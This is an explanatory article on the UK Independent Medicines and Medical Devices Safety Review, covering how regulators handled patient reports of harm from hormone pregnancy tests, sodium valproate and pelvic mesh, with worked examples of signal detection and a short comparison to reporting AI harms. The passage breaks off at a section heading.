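# Why regulators dismissed early patient reports of harm, and what AI incident reporting should learn

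## What did the UK review examine, and how does a report of harm reach a regulator?

In February 2018 Jeremy Hunt, then the UK's health secretary, announced an inquiry into how the healthcare system in England responds when patients report harm from a medicine or medical device. The inquiry, called the Independent Medicines and Medical Devices Safety Review (the Review), was chaired by Baroness Cumberlege, a Conservative peer, and published its report, *First Do No Harm*, in July 2020. It examined three products: hormone pregnancy tests, the epilepsy drug sodium valproate, and pelvic mesh. Patients had campaigned about all three for years, and about the first two for decades, taking their case to journalists and members of parliament because the healthcare system had not taken it up.

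### The three products

Hormone pregnancy tests were tablets that doctors gave to women from the 1950s to the 1970s to test for pregnancy. They contained sex hormones, usually an oestrogen and a progestogen. A woman who was not pregnant would bleed a few days after taking them, and no bleeding meant she was. The market leader was Primodos, made by Schering. All the tests had left the UK market by 1978. Mothers reported miscarriages, stillbirths, and babies with missing or shortened limbs, heart defects, spina bifida and many other conditions. Experts still disagree about whether the tablets caused any of this. In 2017 an expert working group of the Commission on Human Medicines, which advises the government, concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link, though it could not rule out an association. Professor Heneghan, who pooled the existing studies, told the Review that they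 showed a causal link. A second expert group and the European Medicines Agency did not support that finding.

Sodium valproate has been on the UK market since 1972. Doctors prescribe it for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, and it may be the only drug that works for some people with epilepsy. Nobody now disputes that it is a teratogen, a substance that damages a developing baby. According to the research that the Review relied on, about 10% of children exposed in the womb are likely to have physical defects such as spina bifida or a cleft palate, and about 40% are likely to have developmental delay or autism. Mothers complained about the harm to their children and about not being warned, since many had never heard of the risk when they became pregnant. Some 27,000 women of childbearing age in the UK were taking the drug when the Review ended.

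Pelvic mesh is a net, usually of polypropylene, that surgeons implant to hold up pelvic organs that have dropped out of position (prolapse) or to stop urine leaking under pressure (stress urinary incontinence). A ready-made tape for incontinence reached the UK in 1998, and by 2001 implanting it was the most common operation for that condition. Patients reported severe chronic pain, mesh wearing through into the vagina or other organs, repeated infections, difficulty walking and the end of their sex lives. Mesh can cause serious injury, but nobody knows how often it does. Some women appear to have had no complications.

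So the three cases differ, and the Review treated them differently. It found clear physical harm from mesh and valproate. Across all three products, it found only that some patients had suffered avoidable psychological harm. Haskell (2020), in *Cumberlege review exposes stubborn and dangerous flaws in healthcare*, an editorial in the medical journal BMJ, made the same distinction, writing that valproate "can cause" birth defects and that hormone pregnancy tests were "alleged" to.

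### What the inquiry could settle

The review examined the conduct of manufacturers, regulators, clinicians and policy makers. Its terms of reference covered whether they responded to safety concerns quickly and thoroughly enough, whether they could have recognised the problems sooner, and, if they should have acted sooner, why they didn't. Deciding whether hormone pregnancy tests caused birth defects was outside the remit. The closest the panel came was to consider whether the evidence could "reasonably preclude" a possible association, and it concluded that the evidence could not. Small studies of rare harms seldom preclude anything, so this finding does little to settle the causal question. The question of conduct still matters, because a regulator can handle a suspicion badly whether or not the suspicion turns out to be right.

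Cumberlege conducted the review with the physician Sir Cyril Chantler and Simon Whale. They held 16 drop-in events around the UK, met over 700 affected people and relatives, and heard from more than 500 others by letter and email. Between November 2018 and May 2019 they held 78 oral hearings. Patient groups gave evidence first, followed by manufacturers, clinicians, regulators and officials, and the patient groups could speak again at the end.

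The Review had no statutory powers, so it could not compel witnesses or take evidence on oath, and it conceded that it could not be sure it had received every document it asked for. Bayer, which had taken over Schering, asserted legal grounds that kept details of certain documents out of the published report, although the panel had read them. Most of the people who came forward had suffered, and the panel acknowledged that few women with successful mesh operations made contact. The testimony is good evidence of how doctors and officials treated those who complained, but it came from a skewed group and so cannot show how common the injuries were.

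Other bodies had already examined some of the same issues, and the Cumberlege panel did not redo their work. One was the 2017 working group on hormone pregnancy tests. Another was an independent Scottish review of transvaginal mesh, which recommended in March 2017 that surgeons stop implanting mesh through the vagina for prolapse.

### One report, from patient to committee

Most reports of suspected harm from medicines in the UK go through the Yellow Card scheme. It was set up in 1964 in response to thalidomide, a drug often prescribed for morning sickness that caused severe limb and organ damage in babies. The scheme collects spontaneous reports, which are unsolicited accounts of harm that someone suspects a product caused. TSO's *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme* (2004), an official study chaired by Jeremy Metters, set out the founding principles: doctors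 report voluntarily and without delay, nobody has to establish a causal link first, and the authorities keep the reports confidential and never use them for disciplinary purposes.

Suppose a woman took valproate throughout a pregnancy in the early 1990s and suspects it is why her son is slow to talk. Her suspicion would have to pass through many steps before it could affect prescribing.

Before a mother can report the harm, she has to suspect that the tablets she took during pregnancy caused her child's developmental delay. The delay does not show at birth, and the child may not have a proper assessment until primary school. Until 1994 no legislation set out what a patient leaflet had to contain, so she would have had to ask her doctor about risks in pregnancy.

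Then she has to tell a professional, because at that time patients could not submit Yellow Cards themselves. Yellow Card Centre Scotland (2020) describes the doctor as a "middle man". The doctor has to take her concern seriously, and many mothers told the Review that their doctors had not. Women with mesh injuries repeatedly heard that their symptoms were probably the menopause.

A doctor who shares the suspicion still has to fill in the card, unpaid. Some have never heard of the scheme. MHRA's *Yellow Card Scheme looks to the future at 50th anniversary forum* reported that an estimated 85% of healthcare professionals were aware of it. Others may have their own reasons for not reporting. In *Report your own adverse effects*, Robinson (2005) recalled having to insist that her doctor complete a card, although the effect appeared only when she took one particular pill and she had tested this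 by leaving long gaps between doses. Robinson, a former chair of the Patients Association, thought doctors were naturally reluctant to report harm caused by their own prescribing errors.

Once the card arrives, the regulator's staff have to connect it with similar reports. The scheme now receives around 60,000 reports in an average year, according to *The value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated*, by Cave, chief safety officer at the present regulator. Other mothers with the same story may have complained to a hospital or a professional body instead, and the Review noted that such bodies had little obligation to communicate with one another. The Review also heard from women who could not update a card when their symptoms changed.

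Finally, an expert committee weighs the reports alongside any existing studies and advises on a warning, a restriction or a withdrawal. The committee may reasonably judge the evidence too weak. If it does act, the warning still has to get back to the doctor who writes the next prescription and the patient who takes it.

The Committee on Safety of Drugs, set up in 1964, was advisory, and its recommendations took effect only because manufacturers had agreed to follow them. The Medicines Act 1968, which came into force in September 1971, replaced it with the Committee on Safety of Medicines, which could remove a product from the market or change its permitted uses. By 2004 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) was running the Yellow Card scheme on that committee's behalf. The agency still regulates both medicines and devices.

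Devices such as mesh had less oversight than medicines. At the time of the Review, the MHRA had no part in assessing a device before it went on sale and kept no list of medium- and higher-risk devices, so it might learn that a device was in use only when something went wrong. Devices had no equivalent of the Commission on Human Medicines. Patients often did not know which product their surgeon had implanted, and some women did not know they had mesh at all.

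Patients could first report directly in 2005. According to Digital Health's *MHRA to let patients report side-effects online*, they could report online, order a form by phone, or get one at 4,000 GP surgeries. Their data was kept separate from professionals' reports until officials worked out how to combine them. By then, hormone pregnancy tests had been off the market for 27 years, and valproate had been on sale for 33 years.

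*Making medicines safer*, an analysis of the scheme, found that patients sent in 5,180 reports over the first two years. About 58% counted as serious, a similar proportion to professionals' reports. By 2015 patients were supplying 14% of direct reports and had helped detect 15 signals, and by 2020 they were the largest group of reporters. A large share of real harms still goes unreported, and the Review called this under-reporting "gross".

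### What a count of reports can and cannot show

A signal is information that suggests a possible new link between a product and a harm. It is strong enough to investigate but is not proof. To see the difference, suppose that 1,000 women take a tablet in early pregnancy and 1,000 do not, and that some of their babies have a particular birth defect.

| | Babies with the defect | Babies without it | Total |
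|---|---|---|---|
| Took the tablet | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| Did not take it | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Instead of this table, the regulator sees, say, 12 Yellow Cards that name the same defect after the same tablet. That may well be a signal, but it gives no rate, because the regulator doesn't know how many women took the tablet. Twelve cases among 1,000 users would be 1.2%, and among 100,000 users 0.012%. The 12 is also an undercount, since 18 other affected babies went unreported. This is why, as the TSO report warned, nobody can calculate a rate of harm from Yellow Cards. If the tablet caused the whole difference between the groups, 20 of the 30 defects would have happened anyway, and no mother can tell from her own case whether her baby is among the other ten.

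Someone who does have the table can calculate the relative risk, which is the risk among users divided by the risk among non-users, here 3% over 2%, or 1.5. Following thousands of pregnancies is slow and expensive, so researchers often start with the affected babies and ask their mothers what they took. Suppose they find all 50 affected babies and pick 50 healthy ones for comparison. Thirty of the affected babies had mothers who took the tablet, so the odds are 30 to 20. Among the healthy babies, the odds would be about 25 to 25. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.5. When a harm is rare, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, so researchers can use this smaller study to estimate it.

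Chance is one possible explanation for the relative risk of 1.5 in the table. The 95% confidence interval for this figure runs from about 0.86 to 2.62. Such intervals are calculated so that, over many repeated studies, 95% of them would contain the true value. The data therefore fit a tablet that has no effect on the risk (a relative risk of 1) as well as one that more than doubles it. So a finding of "no significant link" here does not show that there is no link. With ten times as many women and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to about 1.26 to 1.79, and chance would be a poor explanation.

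A larger study does not remove confounding, a misleading association that arises because the exposed people already differed from the unexposed. For example, suppose the tablet is harmless, but women with a certain medical history have a 5% risk of the defect and everyone else has a 1% risk. If half of the 1,000 women who took the tablet have that history, the expected number of defects is 25 + 5 = 30. If only a quarter of the 1,000 women in the other group have it, the expected number is 12.5 + 7.5 = 20. The table and the relative risk are then exactly the same as before. A similar objection, about how a 1967 study had chosen its comparison mothers, weighed heavily in UK regulators' handling of hormone pregnancy tests.

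The same problem now arises for artificial intelligence. When one of a widely used chatbot's millions of users comes to harm, or notices that the system has started behaving badly, the complaint may go to the company, a regulator or an online forum, and often it goes nowhere. These complaints are scattered, as the patients' were, and counting them does not give a rate of harm. The NHS holds a national database of prescriptions, so a public body can at least estimate how many women take a drug. With AI, usually only the provider, the company that develops or supplies the system, can count how many people used a particular version of a model, what they used it for and what happened in the conversations. The provider often holds the largest collection of complaints as well.

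## Why did eight years pass before doctors were warned about hormone pregnancy tests?

The first signal about hormone pregnancy tests came from a researcher's study. In October 1967 Isabel Gal, a paediatrician in Surrey, published a letter in *Nature* suggesting that the tablets might cause spina bifida. UK doctors got no official warning until June 1975. The families did not organise until 1978, when they formed the Association for Children Damaged by Hormone Pregnancy Tests, and by then Schering was already taking Primodos off the market. So for most of the eight years, the regulator was discounting Gal's evidence, and later its own.

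The Yellow Card scheme was never likely to raise the alarm, because any harm appeared months after the mother took the tablets and in a different patient, the baby. The mother saw a gynaecologist but took her baby to a paediatrician, and first-time mothers often moved house and changed doctors in between. Bill Inman ran the scheme and was also the government's chief adviser on the tests from 1967 to 1978. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* (Olszynko-Gryn, Bjørvik and colleagues, 2018) quotes his later admission that the scheme's "inability to detect teratogenic drug effects" was one of its fundamental defects.

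### Gal's study and its flaw

Gal and her colleagues compared 100 mothers of babies with spina bifida or hydrocephalus (fluid on the brain) with 100 mothers of healthy babies. According to the German drug bulletin arznei-telegramm, 19 mothers of affected babies had taken hormones of this kind, more than in the comparison group. The difference was the first statistically significant link between the tests and malformations. In a June 1967 letter about funding for further work, a Dr Richter wrote that it looked "as if it could be another thalidomide story".

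The Committee on Safety of Drugs ("the committee", a name also used here for its successor, the Committee on Safety of Medicines) saw the paper before publication. It consulted the Royal College of General Practitioners, a professor of obstetrics, and Dr Smithells, a paediatrician who kept a register of birth defects in Liverpool. Its members accepted that Gal had "prima facie evidence" of a drug effect, but they thought the study had serious flaws. Inman's main objection was that Gal had found the affected families all around the south of England but the comparison mothers at one hospital in Kingston, Surrey.

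The objection was valid. In a study like this, the comparison group has to reflect how common the tablets were among mothers in the areas the affected babies came from, and use varied a lot from place to place. Hospital doctors with their own laboratories rarely prescribed them, but GPs who would have had to send urine away often did. Two doctors in Bristol decided to give Primodos to every woman with a recently missed period who was not clearly pregnant. If, for example, 19% of pregnant women across the south had taken the tablets but only 5% had around Kingston, because urine tests were easy to get there, Gal would have found a large gap even if the tablets were harmless.

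Inman overstated the flaw when he wrote that it "invalidates their work". It meant that nobody could tell whether the results reflected harm from the tablets or local prescribing habits, and he conceded elsewhere that he could not rule out harm. The committee was more dismissive in its press statement than in its own discussions. It reported an expert consensus that there was "no scientific evidence" that the hormones could cause malformations, called Gal's work preliminary, and saw no need for a general warning.

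Schering's British subsidiary was more worried. In 1967 it hired a statistician, Dr Denis Cooke, who compared the growth in Primodos sales with the number of deformities recorded in newborns and found a "rather alarming" correlation. The Independent Medicines and Medical Devices Safety Review treated this as independent support for Gal, but the support is weak, since anything else that grew during the 1960s would also have correlated with sales. Still, it was enough for the subsidiary, which told its German parent in June 1968 that the burden of proof lay with the company, and in July 1969 recommended dropping pregnancy testing from the product's uses. The parent company saw no causal link and no reason to withdraw the product.

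### The committee's own study

Inman thought the matter could be settled if doctors recruited matched pairs of women from the same area and chose at random which of each pair got the tablets and which got a urine test. The committee had no facilities for this, so in 1969 it instead began a study of drugs in pregnancy with the Registrar General's office, working backwards from affected babies as Gal had done. Inman hoped to include at least 2,000 affected babies a year, but ended up with 836 over several years.

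The first results, which reached the committee in June 1970, showed that eight of 87 affected babies had been exposed to the hormones, compared with two of the controls. If there were also 87 controls (the Review gives no total), the odds ratio is about 4.3, with a confidence interval from 0.9 to 21. Chance could still explain the difference, so Inman's later comment that Gal might be right but the matter was "by no means settled" seems fair for that date. In May 1973 Inman reported more exposure than expected among babies with cleft palates and with other abnormalities. Findings published elsewhere that year were mixed. Some papers linked the tests to heart and limb defects, while Oakley and colleagues, using a large group of births, saw little reason to think the tests caused neural tube defects such as spina bifida.

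By November 1974 the committee's figures looked like this:

| | Took a hormone test | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mothers of affected babies | 23 | 113 | 136 |
| Mothers of controls | 9 | 140 | 149 |

The odds ratio is (23 × 140) / (113 × 9), or about 3.2. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 1.4 to 7.1, calculated from the natural logarithm of the ratio, 1.15, and its standard error, √(1/23 + 1/113 + 1/9 + 1/140), or 0.41. This calculation ignores the matching of controls to affected babies, but ignoring matching usually moves an estimate towards 1, so the figure is unlikely to exaggerate the link. Chance had become a poor explanation for the link, but confounding was still a plausible one.

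A summary prepared for the committee's adverse reactions subcommittee said that, if the finding held up, the number of affected babies "could be quite large". It suggested telling the manufacturers and quietly removing pregnancy testing from the products' approved uses. It did not propose warning doctors or patients.

On 28 November 1974 the main committee decided not to tell even the manufacturers, because the information might leak and the study should be finished within six months. The subcommittee objected at its January meeting, fearing criticism if the committee held back a warning "merely to enable a study to be prepared for publication". Inman went to Schering that month, apparently without the main committee's approval. According to an internal Schering memo, he put the odds at 5 to 1 against using the tablets.

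The subcommittee also seems to have misunderstood what was on the market. Primodos had not officially been a pregnancy test since 1970, when a different committee, which advised on NHS prescribing, asked Schering to drop that use. (The file is missing, so nobody knows whether safety was the reason.) Schering agreed, but nobody wrote to doctors, who were supposed to notice changes to a package insert and an entry in a prescribing directory. Roussel, the other big manufacturer, had told Inman in 1969 that it had dropped the use too. Yet its 1972 licence application still listed pregnancy testing. Officials granted the licence without safety data, as they did automatically for products already on sale when the Medicines Act took effect.

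### Two warnings

Inman and his colleagues published their preliminary results in the *British Medical Journal* in April 1975. The published counts, 23 of 149 affected babies and 8 of 149 controls, differ slightly from the November ones. A television programme and an article in *The Times* that month criticised the committee's inaction. When the main committee met on 21 May, its chair, Sir Eric Scowen, was still reluctant to publish a warning before full information was available, but he thought that action by regulators abroad might force the committee to. The subcommittee agreed to a leaflet if it avoided "telling prescribers what to do". The *Sunday Times* covered the story on 25 May, and on 5 June the committee wrote to all doctors about a possible association and recommended that they not normally prescribe the hormones as pregnancy tests.

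After the warning, Gal wrote several times to complain about how the committee had handled the tests. Inman replied in July 1975 that the committee had published even though "our scientific instincts were against this", and said manufacturers had only recently found out that some doctors were still using the tablets as pregnancy tests. But the committee's own interim results had shown pregnant women taking them in 1970, 1973 and 1974. In August Gal complained to Scowen that the committee had known of her findings first-hand since 1967 but had still acted later than the United States, Australia and Ireland. In an internal memo, Inman called the committee "defenceless in the matter of the eight-year delay".

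The letter reduced the use of the tests but did not end it. A *Sunday Times* survey in 1975 found 10 of 12 doctors in South Wales still using them. When an MP asked in November 1976 how the government would stop this, the health minister Roland Moyle answered that treating patients was a matter for doctors' clinical judgment, according to Hansard's *Pregnancy tests*. As far as the Review could find, no regulator asked whether the tablets were still in use as pregnancy tests until 25 October 1977, in a phone call to Schering. The company answered the same day that doctors had written 55,000 Primodos prescriptions in the year to June 1977, 9.3% of them for pregnancy testing. That is about 5,100 women, two years after the warning, not counting other brands.

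The full study had come out on 1 October 1977. On 17 November the committee sent a second letter, this time to pharmacists as well, stating that the association "is confirmed" and that nobody should use hormonal pregnancy tests. Schering asked to end its licences in January 1978, citing falling sales.

### Why the committee waited

The reason Inman gave most often was the weakness of the data, which was a good reason in 1967 but a weaker one later. He came to believe that the mothers' histories explained the whole association. Four times as many mothers of affected babies as control mothers had a family history of abnormalities or had already had an affected child, and such women might be more anxious to have a test. But when he and his co-authors removed those families from the 1977 analysis, the difference remained significant. Another confounder may have contributed, but his own published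 figures showed that the mothers' histories could not account for the whole result.

Lack of staff explains much of the delay in the study. The committee had a handful of doctors and no computer, and Inman did his statistics with a slide rule and a hand-cranked adding machine. He called progress "lamentably slow" and attributed this to more urgent work on contraceptives, asthma deaths and the drug Eraldin. In November 1969, after Gal had sent him more figures, which he found disturbing, he wrote that it was hard to "summon up enough enthusiasm" to give the question priority. The committee could still have written to doctors before the study was finished, as it eventually did.

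Another factor was the contraceptive pill, which contained very similar hormones. In his memoirs Inman called this connection "absolutely taboo" and said he had been advised not to discuss it with anybody. He feared that a scare about the tests would make women stop taking the pill. He had some reason to worry, because in December 1969 news leaked that the committee suspected the pill of causing blood clots, and GPs complained bitterly that they had heard it from frightened patients. Inman later blamed that leak for 100,000 unwanted babies. He also claimed that the committee could hardly stop the tablets' use as pregnancy tests without compromising their other uses, but in 1970 Schering dropped pregnancy testing as a use for Primodos and kept selling it for missed periods. Olszynko-Gryn and colleagues found little sign of the same worry about the pill in other countries.

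Legal concerns gave regulators reasons both to act and to hold back. At the May 1975 meeting, Scowen worried that if the committee knew of an association, it might have a legal duty to warn doctors as soon as possible. But Moyle later argued that once the Medicines Act was in force, officials could not withdraw a product without showing that it was dangerous or something close to it. Before the Act took effect, the committee could only advise.

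A general dislike of publicity lay behind the delay. Inman liked to settle problems privately with the company. Early on he had persuaded one manufacturer to remove a drug that caused jaundice, and he recalled with approval that there had been little publicity. Owen Wade, the subcommittee's deputy chairman in the 1960s, regretted the policy because he thought publicity would have shown doctors that their reports mattered and led more of them to report. Inman never changed his mind about the tests, and wrote in his memoirs that taking action was "the coward's way out".

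### Why the Review thought 1967 was the right year

The Review argued that the committee should have asked whether anyone needed the tablets as a pregnancy test, instead of debating whether the evidence justified a warning. From 1967, NHS hospital laboratories were supposed to test urine for any GP's patient, which posed no risk to the baby. In 1966, outside experts had told health officials that they considered the tablets potentially unreliable and suspected them of causing abortions. So women would have lost little if this use had stopped, and the decision to stop it did not depend on whether Gal was right.

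Inman agreed with much of this in private. He told Gal that the tests were not useful enough "to justify even the slightest risk of teratogenicity". Smithells, whom the committee consulted, had written in 1964 that doctors must stop using a drug in early pregnancy if there were reasonable grounds to suspect it, because it would be "morally indefensible to put the suspicion to the test". (In the same article he judged that hormone tests were probably harmless, on the basis of data he seems never to have published.)

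An earlier warning would have made some women wait longer to learn that they were pregnant, because laboratory testing was patchy outside the big cities and a private urine test cost £2, eight times the five shillings charged for Primodos. But that delay was a small harm next to a suspected birth defect, and other countries weighed it the same way at the time. The Norwegian gynaecologist Per Bergsjø wrote in July 1968 that doctors should abandon the tests, whatever the doubts about Gal's findings, because they were unreliable and harmless alternatives existed. Norway's regulator, which had to consider whether a drug met a medical need, followed this advice in 1970. Finland refused to renew the licence for the tablets in 1971, and Sweden removed pregnancy testing from the approved uses in 1972. This argument is easy to make for hormone pregnancy tests because nobody needed them, but it would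 not be enough for a drug like valproate, which some patients cannot do without.

### What Parliament heard in 1978

The families' association found an ally in Jack Ashley, a Labour MP who had campaigned for thalidomide victims. On 26 May 1978 he asked Moyle whether he accepted that the tests sometimes caused abnormalities. "Until today my answer to that question might have been 'Yes'," Moyle replied. That morning he had received preliminary figures, supplied by Inman, from a large West German study that followed women from early pregnancy. Of 7,870 women, 337 had taken a hormone pregnancy test. At the usual rates, 5.4 of their babies would have had major abnormalities and 74.8 would have had minor ones. The actual numbers were 6 and 76.

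Moyle correctly concluded that the study gave no evidence of harm, and used it to resist a public inquiry. But the study included only six major abnormalities. A count of six is compatible with a true average of about 2.2 to 13.1, or about 0.4 to 2.4 times the expected number. If the tablets had doubled the risk of major abnormalities, a group this size would still have produced six or fewer cases about 9% of the time. The figures did count against a general tripling, which is what the committee's 1974 odds ratio would have meant if it applied to all major defects. They were almost useless for judging the risk of any single defect. If a defect affects one baby in 500, fewer than one case is expected among 337 births, and doubling the risk would add less than one more. There were enough minor abnormalities to give a narrower interval, about 0.8 to 1.3, but a drug that causes spina bifida need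 not cause minor defects.

The final report, *Prospective study of suspected associations between certain drugs*, appeared in 1983 and covered 13,643 pregnancies. It again found no significant increase in major malformations after hormone tests, but the researchers were less confident than Moyle had been. According to Olszynko-Gryn and colleagues, they noted that the odds ratios for Primodos were above 1 with high upper limits, that the lack of significance might reflect small numbers, and that the consensus against using Primodos in pregnancy was "adequate".

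### The dispute over causation

Families had meanwhile sued Schering. The company had 28 expert reports on causation, and the families, who depended on legal aid, had far fewer. According to a Schering memo, Inman told the company in April 1978 that he had destroyed his study's records or made them unrecognisable so that individual claimants could not use them. The memo is the company's account of a conversation, but the Review thought it fitted his conduct in an earlier case, when he refused to hand over records because he feared that doctors would stop sending Yellow Cards. In July 1982 the families' lawyers concluded that there was no reasonable prospect of proving causation, and the families dropped the case, though the judge left them a narrow chance of reopening it.

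After the association relaunched its campaign in 2009 and MPs took it up, the government agreed in 2014 to set up an expert working group, which considered 97 studies of women who had taken the tests. MHRA assessors later summarised the group's reasoning in the Commission on Human Medicines' *Evaluation of review of transient embryonic hypoxia and teratogenicity* (2024). Most of the studies dated from the 1950s to the 1970s, and the group generally judged them poor on at least one of seven quality criteria. It found limited evidence of a weak association with heart defects, limb defects and a blocked gullet, which chance or confounding could explain. It found that the evidence did not support an association with neural tube defects, which Gal had studied first. Small amounts of the hormones could have reached the baby, but the group thought a direct effect unlikely. Its report, which the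 Commission published in November 2017, concluded that the evidence "does not support a causal association" with birth defects or miscarriage.

The families had expected the group to answer a different question, whether there was a "possible association", the phrase used in its terms of reference. Its chair, Dr Gebbie, later told the Review that there was one, which was why the group existed. The minutes of the group's last meeting, in March 2017, recorded that an effect "could not be definitively excluded". The Review compared the draft with the published report and thought the changes made after the Commission's comments left a more definite impression.

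The group had also treated the families badly in person. Marie Lyon, who chaired the association, attended as an observer, so she could answer questions but had no part in the conclusions. She told the Review that the group's chair admonished her at the first meeting for questioning a statement by the MHRA. According to the minutes, the chair reassured her that she would be asked to contribute. Families who came to give evidence got what Gebbie called a "fleeting opportunity" to speak on a busy afternoon, and were very upset. Gebbie accepted that the group could have done more to support them and to explain the scientific methods. The MHRA apologised. One invited expert left the group after Lyon raised a past consultancy. The Review did not think the procedural faults would have changed the scientific conclusions.

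Carl Heneghan and colleagues then combined the studies in a meta-analysis, which produces one weighted average from several studies. The working group had decided that the studies were too different for this to be informative. *Oral hormone pregnancy tests and the risks of congenital malformations* (2018) found that the tests were associated with an increased risk of malformations. The MHRA assessors considered the working group's and Heneghan's sets of studies substantively the same, so the disagreement is mostly about what to do with poor studies. Pooling reduces the effect of chance, but it does not remove any bias that the studies share. The European Medicines Agency replied in 2019 that most of the studies were of questionable quality, so the pooled result was unreliable, and that current clinical data did not support a signal. A second UK expert group also criticised the team's methods.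 Heneghan's result is a reason to think chance alone does not explain the old findings, but it cannot rule out confounding.

Laboratory work has not settled the question either. Neil Vargesson's group reported in 2018 that the hormones in Primodos deformed zebrafish embryos, but a UK expert group noted that the concentrations were several orders of magnitude above those from normal doses. In 2023 Vargesson and two co-authors proposed that the tablets might cause contractions that briefly deprive the embryo of oxygen. Their human evidence of contractions was a 1960 trial in which three women had spotting after taking a similar test and turned out to be pregnant. The MHRA's assessors replied that about a quarter of pregnant women in one large study had some early bleeding. In November 2024 the Commission considered whether the idea deserved a new expert group.

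The courts have not found causation. According to the Health and Social Care Committee's *Primodos* (2026), more than 170 people sued three manufacturers and the health secretary in 2019, and a judge dismissed the claims in May 2023 because there was no new evidence to establish causation. In *A bitter pill* (2024), the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Hormone Pregnancy Tests objects that the government and the manufacturers relied on the 2017 findings to get the claim struck out, and calls for an independent review of those findings.

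The Review had recommended discretionary payments to these families without waiting for proof of causation, because of the stress and the decades spent fighting for recognition. The government apologised in 2020 but has not paid. Henrietta Hughes, England's Patient Safety Commissioner, left the Primodos families out of her 2024 recommendations on redress, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Burnham says he will work to 'get justice' for Primodos victims* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised them his support in October 2026. The government's most recent reply on redress answered a request that covered only valproate and mesh. The Patient Safety Commissioner criticised that reply on 3 December in *Government’s long-awaited response on redress a missed opportunity* (2026). MPs on the Health and Social Care Committee plan to question experts, campaigners and a minister about Primodos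 on 16 December.

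## Why did official figures miss the harms that valproate and mesh patients described?

The committee spent years discounting figures that pointed towards harm from hormone pregnancy tests, but most of the figures on valproate and pelvic mesh looked reassuring. Researchers had often measured something other than what patients complained about, and had stopped before the harm had time to appear. Some studies were too small to show the harm, and nobody was counting how many women had mesh.

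### Valproate: a known hazard and no follow-up

When officials first licensed valproate in 1972, they knew it harmed animal foetuses. That licence lasted one year and restricted the drug to hospitals and specialist epilepsy centres, which had to monitor every patient. In 1974 the Minister of State for Health agreed to a full licence on the understanding that the effects in animals were "of the same order as phenytoin". This was not very reassuring, because the committee already suspected phenytoin, an older epilepsy drug, of causing birth defects. The manufacturers agreed to warn doctors about the animal results, and to recommend valproate for women of childbearing age only in severe cases or when other drugs had failed.

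According to the Independent Medicines and Medical Devices Safety Review, nobody set up a system to record what happened to the babies. The Medical Research Council supported several studies of epilepsy drugs in the 1970s, but none covered harm to the foetus. In 1980 the committee discussed a proposed study of birth defects and medicines taken in pregnancy. The health department could not pay for it, so the adverse reactions subcommittee suggested that a student do it as an elective project, and the committee put off the decision.

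Official figures depended on what doctors chose to report. By 1982 Labaz, the manufacturer, had received information on 106 pregnancies in women taking valproate. The paper that published this number used it to estimate how common neural tube defects were. A later patient leaflet put the risk of spina bifida at 1%, or about one case in 106 pregnancies. At the rates the Review accepted, the same pregnancies would produce about 11 babies with major physical defects and about 42 children with developmental problems. The real numbers may have been quite different, since the risk rises with the dose and the pregnancies a company hears about are not a random sample. But anyone looking only for neural tube defects would have missed nearly all of the harm.

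By 1989 the regulator had received just 26 reports of spina bifida in babies whose mothers had taken valproate. At a risk of 1%, 26 cases would come from at least 2,600 pregnancies, but nobody had counted the pregnancies, so the regulator could not calculate a rate from the reports.

### When the evidence became clear

Spina bifida is visible at birth and normally rare, so it was the first of valproate's harms that doctors noticed. Robert (2019), in *The first serious signal was in 1982*, dates the first real warning to a letter that Robert signed in the *Lancet* in October 1982. It described nine cases and put the risk ratio for mothers taking valproate at 30. In December the committee considered reports from France, decided that the licences needed no formal action, and accepted the company's proposal to tell doctors to monitor pregnancies carefully.

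In 1983 the committee pointed out in its bulletin for doctors that newer epilepsy drugs might look less hazardous only because the evidence against them had not yet accumulated. Two years earlier, the *British Medical Journal* had already recommended carbamazepine or valproate over two older drugs as the first choice for young women, in the absence of further evidence about the risks to the baby.

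In *Risks of congenital malformations in offspring exposed to valproic acid in utero*, Tanoshima and colleagues (2015) tried to work out when each risk had become detectable. They put 59 studies that had followed groups of women in date order and recalculated the combined result each time they added one. The increase in neural tube defects became statistically significant in 1992, when the studies covered only 954 women. The relative risk was then 4.6 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 14.6). The increase in defects of the genitals, urinary tract, muscles and bones became significant in 2004, cleft lip and palate in 2005, and heart defects in 2006.

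Nobody was doing this running calculation at the time, so the dates mark when someone could have known. They don't show that UK regulators overlooked spina bifida, because the datasheet for doctors had mentioned neural tube defects since 1990, two years before the pooled result became significant. The analysis counted only malformations, so it gives no date for the developmental harm, which affects about four times as many children.

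### Harm that appears at school age

A few case reports in the late 1980s suggested that valproate affected children's development. In 1995 the clinical geneticists Jill Clayton-Smith and Dian Donnai published a paper on children with what doctors then called foetal valproate syndrome, a recognisable pattern of facial features, birth defects and learning problems. Other doctors replied that anecdotal reports were weak evidence and that the two geneticists were seeing "a biased subset of children". Clayton-Smith later told the Review that the doctors had said this "quite rightly". Geneticists mostly see children referred by other doctors because something is wrong, so a series of cases from their clinics leaves out exposed children who are unaffected and can't show how common the harm is.

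The obvious next step was to follow a complete group of exposed children until they reached school. The UK Epilepsy and Pregnancy Register, which opened in 1996, came closest, but reporting was voluntary, it recorded at most 30% of pregnancies in women with epilepsy, and it followed them for only three months after the birth. One witness told the Review that a single part-time nurse "really runs the whole thing".

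Suppose 1,000 women take valproate during pregnancy, and the register includes 30% of them. About 100 of the babies will have major physical defects, and the register will record about 30 of these. About 400 of the children will have delayed development or autism (some children are in both groups). The register will record none of these 400, because it checks babies at three months, too early to detect problems such as late talking. Someone who relied on the register would conclude that about 10% of exposed babies came to harm, although that figure is correct only for major physical defects.

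The register was still useful. It has enrolled about 13,000 pregnancies, enough to compare most of the available epilepsy drugs, and its staff later helped other researchers follow children for longer. But in 2004, two decades after the first alarms, a review of published research still found "little evidence" about which epilepsy drugs carried more risk to a child's development. Warnings to UK doctors mentioned developmental delay in 2003, lower verbal IQ in 2005 and autism in 2010. French doctors had read about autism in 2006.

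Rebecca Bromley, a researcher who gave evidence to the Review, thought that money and attention in this field went mainly to physical defects, and that data on developmental problems were harder to collect. She also thought that people had not taken developmental problems seriously, and that most neurologists accepted the link only after regulators acted.

### Why caution was reasonable

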